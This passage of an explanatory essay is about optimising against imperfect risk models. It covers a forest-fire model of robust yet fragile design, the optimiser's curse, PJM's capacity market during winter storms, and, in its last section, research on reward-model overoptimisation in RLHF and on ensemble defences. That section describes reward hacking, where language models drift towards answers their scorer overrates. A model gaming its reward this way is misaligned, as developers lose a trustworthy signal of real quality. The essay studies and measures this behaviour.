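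The forester knows the probability of a spark at each site. Carlson and Doyle's formula makes a spark more than 10²⁰ times as likely in one corner of the grid as in the opposite corner. Their program starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always at the site that gives the highest expected yield. Filling the grid this way takes about half a million trial placements.

The best forests have yields above 90%. Random planting on a large grid cannot do better than about 59%, because at that density the patches join into one that spans the forest. In the dangerous corner, the optimised forest has many small patches surrounded by firebreaks. Where fires rarely start, it has a few large patches, since a firebreak there would take up space and hardly ever stop a fire. Carlson and Doyle found the same pattern when they planted every site except for straight firebreaks across the grid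 and searched for the best places to put them.

This layout has two weaknesses. One tree in the wrong place can bridge a firebreak and let a fire through, whereas one extra tree makes little difference to a random forest. The layout also depends on the spark probabilities used to plan it. If the forester plans for a bell-shaped distribution and the sparks then fall evenly, large fires become more common than small ones, because a spark is more likely to land in a large patch.

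### Where the large fires come from

Even when the spark probabilities are right, the optimised forest has occasional very large fires. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derive their frequency from the cost of firebreaks. Let p be the density of sparks at some place and s the area of the patch there, as a share of the forest. A spark burns the whole patch, so each unit of ground adds p × s to the expected loss. The length of firebreak around a patch grows with √s, so its cost per unit of ground is proportional to 1/√s. With k for the unit cost of firebreaks, the forester minimises

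p s + 2k/√s,

and setting the derivative to zero gives

s = (k/p)^(2/3).

Where sparks are eight times rarer, the best patches are four times larger.

For a bell-shaped distribution in two dimensions, the chance that a spark lands where the spark density is below p is proportional to p. Those are the places with patches larger than s, so the chance of a fire at least as large as s is also proportional to p, which is k/s^(3/2). This power law has a heavy tail, so a fire 100 times as large is only 1,000 times less likely. The spark distribution has no such tail, because a bell curve falls off extremely fast. The optimisation produces the heavy tail by leaving large patches wherever sparks are unlikely.

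An invented example shows what happens when the probabilities are wrong. A forest has two equal halves, and the forester's map puts 99.9% of sparks in the north and 0.1% in the south. According to the formula, southern patches should be 100 times as large as northern ones. For example, each southern patch might cover 10% of the whole forest and each northern patch 0.1%. A second forester ignores the map and uses the same total length of firebreak to divide the forest into equal patches, each covering 0.33% of it.

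| Layout | Average loss if the map is right | Average loss if sparks fall evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the map | 0.11% | 5.05% |
| Equal patches | 0.33% | 0.33% |

The optimised forest loses a third as much as the forest with equal patches when the map is right, and 15 times as much when sparks fall evenly. Equal patches are better only if the south gets more than 2.3% of the sparks, 23 times its share on the map. That would be a large error for a measured rate, but assuming independence has produced larger errors.

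### A forester who fears large fires

Newman and colleagues objected that maximising the average yield is unwise even with a perfect map, because the heavy tail makes ruinous fires too common. They compared it to gambling: a gambler who always maximises the expected return will eventually go broke. Their forester instead maximises the average of a utility,

u(s) = (1 − s)^α / α,

where s is the share of the forest that burns. With α = 1 this is the same as maximising yield. Lower values of α give large losses extra weight, and below zero the forester would do anything to avoid losing the whole forest. Newman and colleagues called the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

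They simulated forests of 128 by 128 sites to find how much yield was lost. The last column below compares large fires with small ones, using their formula for fire sizes.

| α | Losing half the forest, compared with losing a tenth | Average yield | Fires that burn half the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times as bad | 90.4% | As in the original model |
| −3 | 19 times as bad | 90.0% | 4 times rarer |
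| −5 | 45 times as bad | 88.8% | 13 times rarer |

At α = −5, fires that burn 80% of the forest become about 900 times rarer, and fires that burn all of it disappear. Yield falls by 1.6 percentage points. The loss is small because yield changes little when the layout is close to the best one. Newman and colleagues warn that the loss could be larger in other models.

They also conjectured that a risk-averse design would cope better with gaps in the firebreaks and changes in where sparks fall, because its largest patches are smaller. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the improvement may be small. A risk-averse forester gives large fires more weight but still multiplies that weight by the probabilities on the map. In the two-halves example, α = −5 shrinks the southern patches only from 10% of the forest to about 7.5%, and the average loss is still 3.8% if sparks fall evenly. Risk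 aversion helps most where a patch covers much of the forest.

Carlson and Doyle mention a simpler remedy that engineers often use, which is to stop short of the peak yield. This margin can protect against hazards such as several sparks at once, but it also works only if the extra firebreaks go where they are needed. A forester who puts them all in the north gets no protection from a spark in the south.

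### The optimiser's curse

The forester's map was wrong in a particular way, but choosing the design that looks best leads to disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

The proof is short. Write V for the estimated value of a design and μ for its true value. Suppose A has the highest estimate, so the designer picks it, while B is truly the best. (They may be the same design.) Then V_A is at least V_B, because the designer picked A, and μ_A is at most μ_B, because B is the best. Subtracting gives

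V_A − μ_A ≥ V_B − μ_B.

The estimates don't affect which design is truly best, so the error on the right averages zero. The error on the left, which is the designer's disappointment, must therefore average at least zero.

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate when all the designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The winning estimate is then the most favourable of n draws from a normal distribution. Errors in a risk estimate usually multiply the true risk rather than add to it, so the last column converts the result to a factor, for a model whose estimates are typically off by a factor of three.

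| Equally good designs compared | Winner's estimate is too high by | Winner looks safer than it is by |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 1.5 | 5 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 16 times |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 35 times |

If 100 designs all have a true risk of one in 10,000, the design with the lowest estimated risk will typically appear to have a risk of one in 160,000. Ordinary noise in the estimates is enough to cause this difference.

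The curse weakens when some designs are better than others, because the design that looks best is then more likely to be the best. For three designs spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the designer picks the best one 73% of the time. When the spacing is three standard deviations, the average disappointment is only 0.07. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction showed that the curse fades much more slowly than they had thought as the differences between designs grow.

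### What the correction needs

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about designs of that type. Suppose their true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation σ. The corrected value is

w V + (1 − w) m, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

If the designs' true values vary as much as the estimates err, w is one half, and the correction moves every estimate halfway to the mean. If the designs are all equally good, w is zero, and the correction replaces every estimate with the mean. If the prior is right, the corrected value is the average true value of a design given its estimate, so picking the design with the highest corrected value brings no disappointment on average.

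When every estimate is equally noisy, the correction lowers the winner's score but doesn't change which design wins. In that case, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, is right to say that the estimate is at fault, not the decision. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which design wins. Suppose designs score 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Design A scores 10 with a standard error of 3, and design B scores 8 with a standard error of 1. The correction lowers A to 6.5 and B only to 7.4, so the designer should pick B. Estimates for new technology tend to be noisier than those for old, so a designer who skips the correction will choose new technology too often.

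The analyst can estimate m and τ from the scores themselves, if there are enough of them. If the scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 3, the true values must have a variance of 1. Smith and Winkler and the blog post all recommend methods of this kind. But σ has to be estimated from other data, such as repeated measurements. These methods can work well where data are plentiful. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested such a correction in simulations and on real data at Meta. It reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

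A risk analyst is worse off, because a PRA repeated with the same list of failures has the same omissions every time. The results would agree closely, so an analyst who estimated σ from them would make almost no correction.

### Errors that favour one kind of design

The formula also assumes that errors are independent across designs. If an error affects all the designs, its effect depends on whether it affects them equally.

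If a model omits an earthquake that would destroy any of the designs, every risk estimate is too low by the same amount. The ranking does not change, so the designer still picks the right design but underestimates its risk. A multiplier based on past accidents, like the one from the reactor record, is a fair correction for that underestimate.

An error that understates the risk of only one kind of design is more harmful, because it changes which design is chosen. Assuming that pumps fail independently makes four identical pumps look as safe as two pairs of different types, so a designer will buy whichever is cheaper, usually the identical ones. The forester's map similarly understates the risk of any layout with few firebreaks in the south.

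Searching through more designs makes this worse. Suppose two kinds of design are equally good, but the model overrates one kind by one standard deviation of the ordinary noise. With one design of each kind, the overrated one wins 76% of the time, and with 500 of each, an overrated design wins about 97% of the time. Noise has more chances to produce a high score in both groups, but a design of the other kind now needs an exceptionally lucky estimate to beat the best of 500 overrated ones. The same problem arises in capacity markets, which pay power plants for their modelled reliability, and in reward hacking, where training pushes an AI system towards whatever its scoring overrates.

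The Bayesian correction does not fix this bias unless the analyst knows which kind of design the model overrates. With a single prior for all the designs, the correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, so the overrated design still ranks first. An analyst who suspects the bias can give designs with identical backups a separate prior, which amounts to putting the shared cause of failure back into the model.

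### How far the forest resembles anything real

Carlson and Doyle wrote that the model was "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", but they saw the same combination of strength and fragility in power grids, computer networks and living cells. Two years later, in *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they called "robust yet fragile" behaviour one of the most important features of complexity and said it was no accident.

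Much of the early evidence for this wider claim was that many real disasters follow power laws. Real forest fires do, but Newman and colleagues pointed out that in their version of the model a fire 100 times as large is 1,000 times rarer, while in real records it is only about ten times rarer. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle traced the mismatch to the derivation's assumption that firebreaks are dense enough for patch sizes to vary smoothly. A version of the model with scarce firebreaks gives the tenfold figure.

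Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005), in *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, compared the scarce-firebreak version with fire records from several regions and found a close fit. One record covers about 800 fires over 85 years in Los Padres National Forest in California, where the 15 largest fires account for half the burned area. But nobody designed the vegetation there, and Moritz and colleagues concede that natural landscapes have no clear equivalent of the forester's firebreaks and that ecologists know of no process that selects whole ecosystems for their yield. They also ran a detailed fire simulator without explicit optimisation, and its results followed the same curve except for the very largest fires. A good fit is therefore weak evidence of optimisation.

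Other critics find the power law itself unsurprising. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to get theirs. At least one of these is just the geometric relation between a patch's area and its edge, so the objection makes the result less remarkable but not wrong. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a review of the subject, describes a mathematically similar model of species extinction that has no designer.

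Carlson and Doyle had already called the power law the least important feature of their forest. The fragility does not depend on the power law, as the example with two halves shows. It requires only that protection is limited, that designers put it where the model shows the most risk, and that the model is wrong about where the risk is. Whether this describes a particular system depends on how people built it. Some engineers deliberately don't allocate protection this way. The fire rule that followed Browns Ferry, for example, applies however unlikely a fire may be at a given spot.

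The forest is also less able to respond to damage than most real systems. Its trees cannot react and nobody fights the fire, whereas the operators at Browns Ferry could improvise. The forest also has a single designer, while many people with different interests build a power grid or a road network. *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance* (2011) replaces the forester with independent players who each look after their own interests.

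The model most closely resembles real planning when planners use software to divide a fixed budget among known hazards. Four national forests in southern California have 5,021 kilometres of firebreaks, divided into 2,341 segments, which is more than the agencies can easily maintain. *An optimization model to prioritize fuel treatments* uses simulated fires to rank the segments for treatment under a limited budget. Such simulators draw on past fires and weather, so a segment can rank low either because fires are rare there or because the record happens to contain few.

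Planners can check for this problem by testing a finished plan on fires they didn't use to make it. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025) applies this kind of test to engineering designs optimised on a set of sample conditions. Designs optimised for the worst case in the sample were more robust than designs that fitted the sample too closely. But the worst case in the sample is still a recorded case, and for the forester whose forest has two halves, it might well be another fire in the north.

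## Power supply in the eastern United States: generators that fail together in the cold

PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest American power market, also plans from a record with very few bad days. It serves more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It owns no power plants and instead holds auctions in which plant owners promise to be available in a later year. It uses a risk model to set how much capacity to buy and how much each plant counts toward that total.

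### From a blackout standard to a payment

PJM aims for a grid that runs short of power on no more than one day in ten years. *PJM ELCC / RRS Model Evaluation* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review PJM commissioned from the consulting firm E3, describes how PJM turns this standard into an amount of capacity. Analysts simulate thousands of years of weather, demand and breakdowns, and scale demand up or down until the simulated grid falls short on 0.1 days a year. The reserve margin is the extra capacity this requires, as a percentage of forecast peak demand. With a peak of 160,000 megawatts (MW) and a margin of 19%, PJM needs plants with a combined capacity of about 190,000 MW.

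The standard counts the days with a shortage, so a slight shortage lasting an hour is treated the same as a severe one lasting all day. It covers only shortages of capacity, not the sudden disturbances that grids handle with automatic load shedding.

PJM credits most plants with less than their full capacity. It identifies the "critical hours" in the simulation, when extra energy would make shortages smaller or rarer, and credits each type of plant with its average availability in those hours. Most of these hours fall on winter mornings and evenings, so solar panels get very little credit. The payments below assume the price cap for the 2027/28 auction, $333.44 a day for each credited megawatt.

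| Type of plant | Share of its size that counts | Yearly payment for 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels that track the sun | 8% | $1.0 million |
| Onshore wind | 41% | $5.0 million |
| Four-hour batteries | 58% | $7.1 million |
| Ten-hour batteries | 78% | $9.5 million |
| Customers who agree to cut their use | 92% | $11.2 million |

These payments influence which plants companies build and keep open, so the market as a whole tends towards the cheapest mix of plants that meets the model's requirements. If the model overrates one type of plant, PJM will buy too much of it. This is a case of the optimiser's curse in which the errors favour one kind of design.

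### Breakdowns as coin tosses

Planners traditionally assumed that power plants break down independently. *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events* (Murphy, Sowell and Apt) describes standard American practice as of 2018. Planners used five years of records to calculate how often each plant was out of action, then assumed it would be out with that probability in every hour of the coming year, regardless of the weather or what happened to other plants.

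In a simplified fleet of 1,000 plants of 190 MW, each out of action 5% of the time, an average of 9,500 MW is unavailable. If the plants fail independently, the standard deviation is only about 1,300 MW, because fewer breakdowns at some plants usually balance extra ones at others. In December 2022 PJM lost about 46,000 MW at once, which would be 28 standard deviations above the average. Larger plants make the total more variable, but even if the same capacity came from 1,000 MW plants, the loss would be 12 standard deviations above the average, and would practically never happen if failures were independent.

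Murphy, Sowell and Apt replaced the fixed probability with one that changes every hour. Using 23 years of records for 1,845 generators in PJM's region, they fitted two curves for each generator, one for the chance that it fails in the next hour if it is working and one for the chance that it stays broken if it has failed. Both chances depend on temperature and demand. Temperature mattered for every type of generator, and its effect was strongest for gas and diesel generators in the cold and for nuclear generators in the heat. As in the earlier example of two generators, but on a larger scale, a shared condition makes failures more likely on some days than on others, and here that condition is temperature.

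Murphy, Lavin and Apt (2020), in *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability*, calculated that letting outages depend on temperature would raise PJM's required reserve margin for the year beginning June 2018 from 15.9% to 22.9%, or by roughly 10,000 MW. PJM had actually bought a margin of 26.6%, which happened to exceed the higher requirement by 3.7 percentage points.

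### A surplus that nobody had planned

Murphy, Lavin and Apt considered those last 3.7 points excessive. This surplus cost $315 million a year, which implied that PJM valued avoiding each megawatt-hour of blackout at about $700,000, roughly 100 times the figure that grid operators normally use. Dividing $315 million by $700,000 suggests that the surplus prevented only about 450 megawatt-hours of blackouts a year in their model.

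That judgement depends on how complete the model was. If it left out nine-tenths of the blackouts that the surplus would prevent, the implied value falls to $70,000, which is still ten times the usual figure, so the surplus may well have been poor value even then.

Murphy and colleagues' second recommendation, a separate target for each month, was riskier. They suggested it because more than 95% of the risk in their model fell in July, and it could reduce PJM's purchases over the year by about 16%. PJM's current model puts 87% of the risk in winter. Some of the shift to winter is real, because solar power has grown and more homes have electric heating. But an outage rate based on temperature also leaves out causes that make many plants fail together at a given temperature, such as a failure of the gas supply. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, Murphy and colleagues said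 that outages in long spells of extreme weather needed more research. If PJM had set monthly targets from such a model, it would have entered December 2022 with less capacity.

An unplanned margin protects customers as well as a planned one, but PJM had no target that would preserve it. Figures in Connell's (2025) presentation for PJM show how quickly the rest of the margin disappeared.

| Year from June | Target margin | Margin bought |
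|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15.9% | 26.6% |
| 2024 | 14.7% | 20.5% |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | 19.1% | 18.9% |

Data centres raised demand while older plants closed. The target also rose in 2025, when PJM started using a new model. Over the last three rows of the table, the price rose from $29 to $329 per megawatt-day. In July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that its auction for 2028/29 had fallen 6,831 MW short of the one-day-in-ten-years requirement, with a margin of 14.7%. The previous auction had fallen about 6,500 MW short. The region as a whole had never missed the requirement before those two auctions.

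### The polar vortex and Winter Storm Elliott

On 7 January 2014, during an outbreak of Arctic air known as the polar vortex, the temperature across PJM's region fell to −1°F (−18°C). Demand reached nearly 143,000 MW, a winter record at the time, while many plants were out of service. PJM responded by scheduling plants more cautiously before cold weather. The plants ran well on 20 February 2015, even though it was slightly colder and demand was slightly higher than on that day in 2014.

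Winter Storm Elliott arrived just before Christmas 2022, and at the worst point about 46,000 MW was out of action, roughly a quarter of the fleet. The temperature dropped unusually fast, by about 30°F in 12 hours, compared with 22°F in 2014, and gas production fell much further than in other recent cold spells. The cold itself was not exceptional, since the region had had 23 colder days than 24 December 2022 since 1993. Nor was demand, which Sotkiewicz notes did not make PJM's ten highest winter peaks, although a forecast made on the morning of 23 December was nearly 8% too low for that evening.

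PJM avoided cutting off customers in both storms, though it came close to running out of reserves.

### Drawing whole days from the record

PJM's new model includes such events. It takes the weather of a day since 1993 and estimates the demand that weather would produce today. It then randomly picks a day since June 2012 in the same band of temperature and humidity, and uses the whole fleet's performance on that day, including wind and solar. That performance reflects any failures plants had together, whether from frozen valves, empty pipelines or a cause nobody identified.

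PJM uses 31 years of weather records. It makes 13 versions of each year by shifting the weather by up to six days in either direction, so that the weather from a cold Sunday can also fall on a busy Monday. It runs each version with 100 draws of plant performance, for a total of 40,300 simulated years.

According to PJM (2025), two days accounted for 62% of the hours of shortage in tests based on the auction for 2026/27, with 42% from 7 January 2014 and 20% from 24 December 2022. Running more simulations reduces the random noise but adds no new storms. Two such events in 12 years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 50 years to more than one every two years.

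### What the new model still leaves out

The simulation includes weather from January 1994, when PJM had to cut off customers. The temperature fell to −10.6°F on 19 January that year. The coldest day since 2012 reached only −2.0°F, so the simulation has to pair the 1994 weather with plant performance from milder days. This assumes that such cold would cause outages no worse than those since 2012. PJM calls this "a relatively optimistic assumption".

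Ming and colleagues count only seven days of plant performance in the coldest band, including the February day in 2015 when the plants did well. Elliott was a little warmer and falls in a separate band, so the simulation never applies its outages to the coldest days.

Shifting the weather by a few days causes a larger error. PJM shifts demand but not the temperature band from which it draws plant performance, so a simulated day can combine the demand of extreme cold with the outages of a mild day. Versions without a shift have more than twice as many days of shortage as the average version. Correcting this error alone would raise the required margin by 3.3 points, more than most of the changes in dispute.

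The model also draws each day's performance independently of the day before, although a plant that breaks on Monday is often still broken on Tuesday. Ming and colleagues expect this to matter little until the grid relies heavily on batteries, which run down during a long shortage. The model gives batteries a fixed outage rate too (5.1% for the four-hour type), so cold never causes them to fail together in the simulation.

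Some errors make the model overstate the required margin. It limits every plant to its summer rating, although gas turbines can produce more power in cold air. Allowing for the difference would add as much as 8,561 MW in winter and lower the required margin by about 1.1 points. The model also assumes that plants insulated after 2014 would still freeze as they did then.

### Should the two storms stay in the data?

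In the summer of 2025 Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, proposed removing both storms from the plant records. It also proposed rating each plant separately and giving credit for higher winter output (*Executive Summary for the IMM Proposal*, 2025).

Its argument for the removal was that PJM no longer operates the grid as it did in those storms. PJM now orders plants to start early before severe cold, which gives them time to buy gas and warm up. If that prevents many of the failures, the old records describe a system that no longer exists, and customers are paying to insure against that system's failures. Results from January 2025 support this. Demand set a winter record of 143,700 MW, well above Elliott's, yet breakdowns peaked at only about 17,000 MW. Also, when two days account for most of the risk, an error about either one affects every plant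 owner's income and every customer's bill.

PJM replied that early scheduling had probably helped but that nobody could tell how much. It had also scheduled plants early in 2015, with good results, seven years before the failures during Elliott. The cold in January 2025 was also milder than in 2014, and it came on more slowly than in 2014 or during Elliott, with temperatures falling about 15°F in 12 hours. Plant owners' answers to a PJM survey indicated that up to 28,000 MW was at risk of failing in the cold while already running. Starting early would not help those plants or stop gas wells from freezing.

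PJM's memo also raises a moral hazard. If owners expect PJM to delete a bad storm from its data after promising to operate differently, they have less reason to spend money on insulation or backup fuel. Owners who have already spent it would lose part of their reward.

The outage rate in January 2025 peaked at 9.2%, almost double the yearly average of 5.1%, and PJM suggests that early scheduling may therefore have worked less well than hoped. This argument is weaker than PJM's others because outages usually rise in the cold, and there are no data on what the rate would have been without early scheduling.

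Removing the storms would lower the required margin by only about 1.6 percentage points, or some 2,600 MW, even though those two days account for most of the risk. This is because PJM always adjusts the simulated grid to fall short one day in ten years. Without the storms, the grid can carry more demand before reaching that limit, but as demand rises, hot July evenings soon become the main danger.

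The effect on individual plants is much larger, because their credit depends on which hours are critical. The average credit for some types would change by up to 37 percentage points, and a change of that size is worth about $4.5 million a year for 100 MW at the capped price. The model would then place most of the risk in summer, and the market would pay for plants that perform well in the heat. If such storms could still happen, PJM would have a slightly smaller fleet and, over time, one less suited to winter. Moving protection to the wrong half is also the error that caused the damage in the simulated forest.

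I find PJM's case for keeping the storms in the record stronger, because a few good winters are weak evidence that a failure which struck twice in nine years has gone away. But the record need not include every plant that failed. PJM's memo says that early scheduling probably helped plants that could get fuel only with advance notice, or could start only before the temperature fell. Analysts could estimate which of the plants that failed during Elliott fit either description, remove those failures and keep the rest. PJM said it was open to including its scheduling in the model if analysis supported the change.

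### Letting old storms fade

Ming and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of old events gradually. Each time new events occur in similar weather, the older ones lose a fraction α of their weight:

weight = (1 − α)ᵏ,

where k is the number of newer rounds of events. In their example, the latest events, from 2024, have full weight, those of 2022 have a weight of 1 − α, and those of 2014, three rounds back, have (1 − α)³. If α is 0.2, the 2014 outages keep 51% of their weight. Time alone changes nothing, so a run of mild winters does not erase a storm. Plants have to go through the cold again.

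The formula has a rough statistical justification. Suppose an unimproved fleet would suffer mass outages in a fraction α of cold spells. Its chance of getting through k spells without any is (1 − α)ᵏ, so k good spells multiply the odds that the fleet is unimproved, rather than completely fixed, by that factor. Two of the six winters since 2012 on PJM's list of the coldest days brought mass outages, which suggests an α of about one-third. PJM tested 0.2 and 0.3. The justification fails if the new spell also brings mass outages, because the formula still reduces the weight of the old storm even though the new outages are evidence that the problem persists.

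This approach would do little to address the market monitor's complaint. In PJM's tests on the 2026/27 auction, it cut the 2014 storm's share of the shortage hours from 42% to 20%, but it made the model more dependent on Elliott, whose share rose from 20% to 38%. The required margin fell by only 0.1 points. In later tests that added the winter of 2024/25 and used an α of 0.3, Elliott's worst day alone accounted for 63% of the risk (PJM, 2025).

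PJM had included a similar weighting in its package of changes, along with better alignment of weather and outages and higher winter ratings. Its members voted on that package and the alternatives on 20 August 2025, but none got the required two-thirds majority. PJM's *Effective Load Carrying Capability Senior Task Force Monthly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the matter was still open in February 2026, with another meeting planned to decide the next steps. Ming and colleagues had meanwhile judged the existing model fit for purpose and called none of their 14 suggested improvements strictly necessary, which is generous given the model's 3.3-point error in a known direction.

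### Winter Storm Fern

In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern began the longest spell of extreme cold since the 1990s. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Winter Outlook* (2026), hourly demand peaked above 130,000 MW on eight days in a row, and PJM kept the power on. In written testimony, Goggin (2026) reports that outage rates in PJM's region at the storm's peak demand were 12% for gas plants, 18% for coal and 7% for wind.

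This was much better than Elliott, as one would expect from the market monitor's argument. Fern was also a long cold spell, which day-by-day sampling represents poorly. But conditions were easier than they might have been. Cape Gazette's *PJM* (2026) reports from PJM's own review that temperatures were higher than expected and that closed schools and offices reduced demand. The federal government also helped. Fern is good evidence that the fleet can get through a long freeze with early scheduling, but weaker evidence about how it would handle a sudden drop in temperature combined with a collapse in gas production.

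Early scheduling also costs money, and PJM may not always be free to use it. The utility Monongahela Power is seeking $145 million over Fern. It claims that PJM may have broken its own rules by scheduling gas plants in advance (Howland, 2026, *PJM urges FERC to dismiss Mon Power ‘fishing expedition’*). PJM has asked the federal regulator to dismiss the complaint. If PJM lost and had to schedule less cautiously, the main reason for dropping the two storms would weaken.

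PJM also tests plants that have stood idle for weeks, and inspectors expected to visit 30 to 35 sites in 2026. Before 2023, they visited fewer than ten a year. Plants that hosted visits have had lower outage rates than others, but owners who welcome inspectors may also be more careful.

PJM expects to have 182,426 MW available for the winter of 2026/27. It forecasts peak demand of about 147,500 MW, plus 3,200 MW of exports. If it lost 17,000 MW at that peak, as it did in January 2025, it would still have nearly 15,000 MW to spare. If it lost 46,000 MW, as it did in Elliott, it would be about 14,000 MW short before using emergency measures or calling on customers who have agreed to cut their use.

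## Reward models in AI training: when the estimators share an error

Power companies take years to respond to an error in PJM's capacity model. Training can adapt a language model to an error in its scoring much sooner, because training searches for higher scores.

Developers who want a language model to give answers that people like cannot have a person judge every answer it produces in training. Instead they collect a limited number of comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. They use these to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

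1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so a lead of one point means 73% and a lead of two points means 88%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. The procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The reward model only estimates the quality of an answer, and it was trained on the answers in the comparisons. As the language model's training goes on, its answers become less like the ones in the comparisons, and the kinds of answer that the reward model overrates become more common. Researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation once the true quality starts to fall.

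### A score that rises while quality falls

Measuring true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

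They optimised the small model's score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself in many small steps. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

To describe the curve, they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, using a statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With d for its square root, the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows

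R = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the reward model's errors take the improvement back. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. They chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

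The optimiser's curse doesn't explain the fall in quality by itself. Gao and colleagues show that if the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, answers chosen for their high scores are on average worse than those scores suggest, but expected quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, something else must go wrong, such as errors that grow as the answers become less like the ones people compared.

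Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall for these methods, described by the same formula as for reinforcement learning. Correcting for length, which models commonly exploit, did not remove the fall and may have made it worse.

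### Five reward models instead of one

An obvious defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

- the mean of the scores
- the minimum
- the mean less a penalty for disagreement, mean − λ × variance

Suppose four of five reward models give a bad answer 1 point and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give a good answer 1.5. The bad answer wins on the mean, by 2 to 1.5. Taking the minimum lowers the bad answer's score to 1, and the disagreement penalty, with λ at 0.5, lowers it to 0, so the good answer wins under either rule. But if all five models give the bad answer 6 points, it wins under every rule. Both defences rely on the models disagreeing wherever the estimate is wrong, which is a form of the independence assumption.

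Being more pessimistic doesn't help. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are limits or approximations of one formula,

−β log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the models. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. In between, the result is roughly the mean less the variance divided by 2β. If every model gives the same score, the formula returns that score whatever β is.

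Coste and colleagues used a gold model like the one described above and ensembles of five small reward models. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels, because people often disagree about which answer is better. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles scored about 30% better than single reward models when the labels were clean and up to 75% better when they were noisy. They saw no over-optimisation at up to 12,500 samples per question when they used the ensemble's minimum score or penalised disagreement, but they did see it when they used the mean with noisy labels.

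Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. Without one, using the minimum score or the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. The minimum score is too high only if all five models score an answer too highly, so the models must have shared some errors. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining over-optimisation without visibly reducing the final quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

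But many of the errors were not shared. With clean labels, training against the mean almost tripled the variance among the five models, so training was moving towards answers they disagreed about. The disagreement penalty largely prevented this.

### Models that differ from the start

The five models in that experiment all started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, the short final training on comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

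The 25 reward models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones predicted people's choices with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same one 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

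A reward model scored its highest-rated summary out of 64 as 2.2 points better than a random one. Models with the same pretraining put the gap at 2.0 points, and models with different pretraining put it at 1.7. Compared with the models with different pretraining, the first model overestimated the gap, and the models with the same pretraining shared about half of that overestimate. The true overestimate may be larger, because even the models with different pretraining were trained on the same comparisons.

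Ensembles with varied pretraining also worked better. When five large reward models with different pretraining scored 64 summaries, the one with the highest mean score beat an ordinary summary 90.0% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% when the five differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 89.5%, slightly worse than the plain mean.

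The table below gives results for reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The larger reward model again supplies the scores. A lower KL penalty lets the language model move further from its starting point.

| Weight of the KL penalty | Single model | Five fine-tunings, mean | Five pretrainings, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 0.3 | −0.78 | −0.79 | −0.78 |
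| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |

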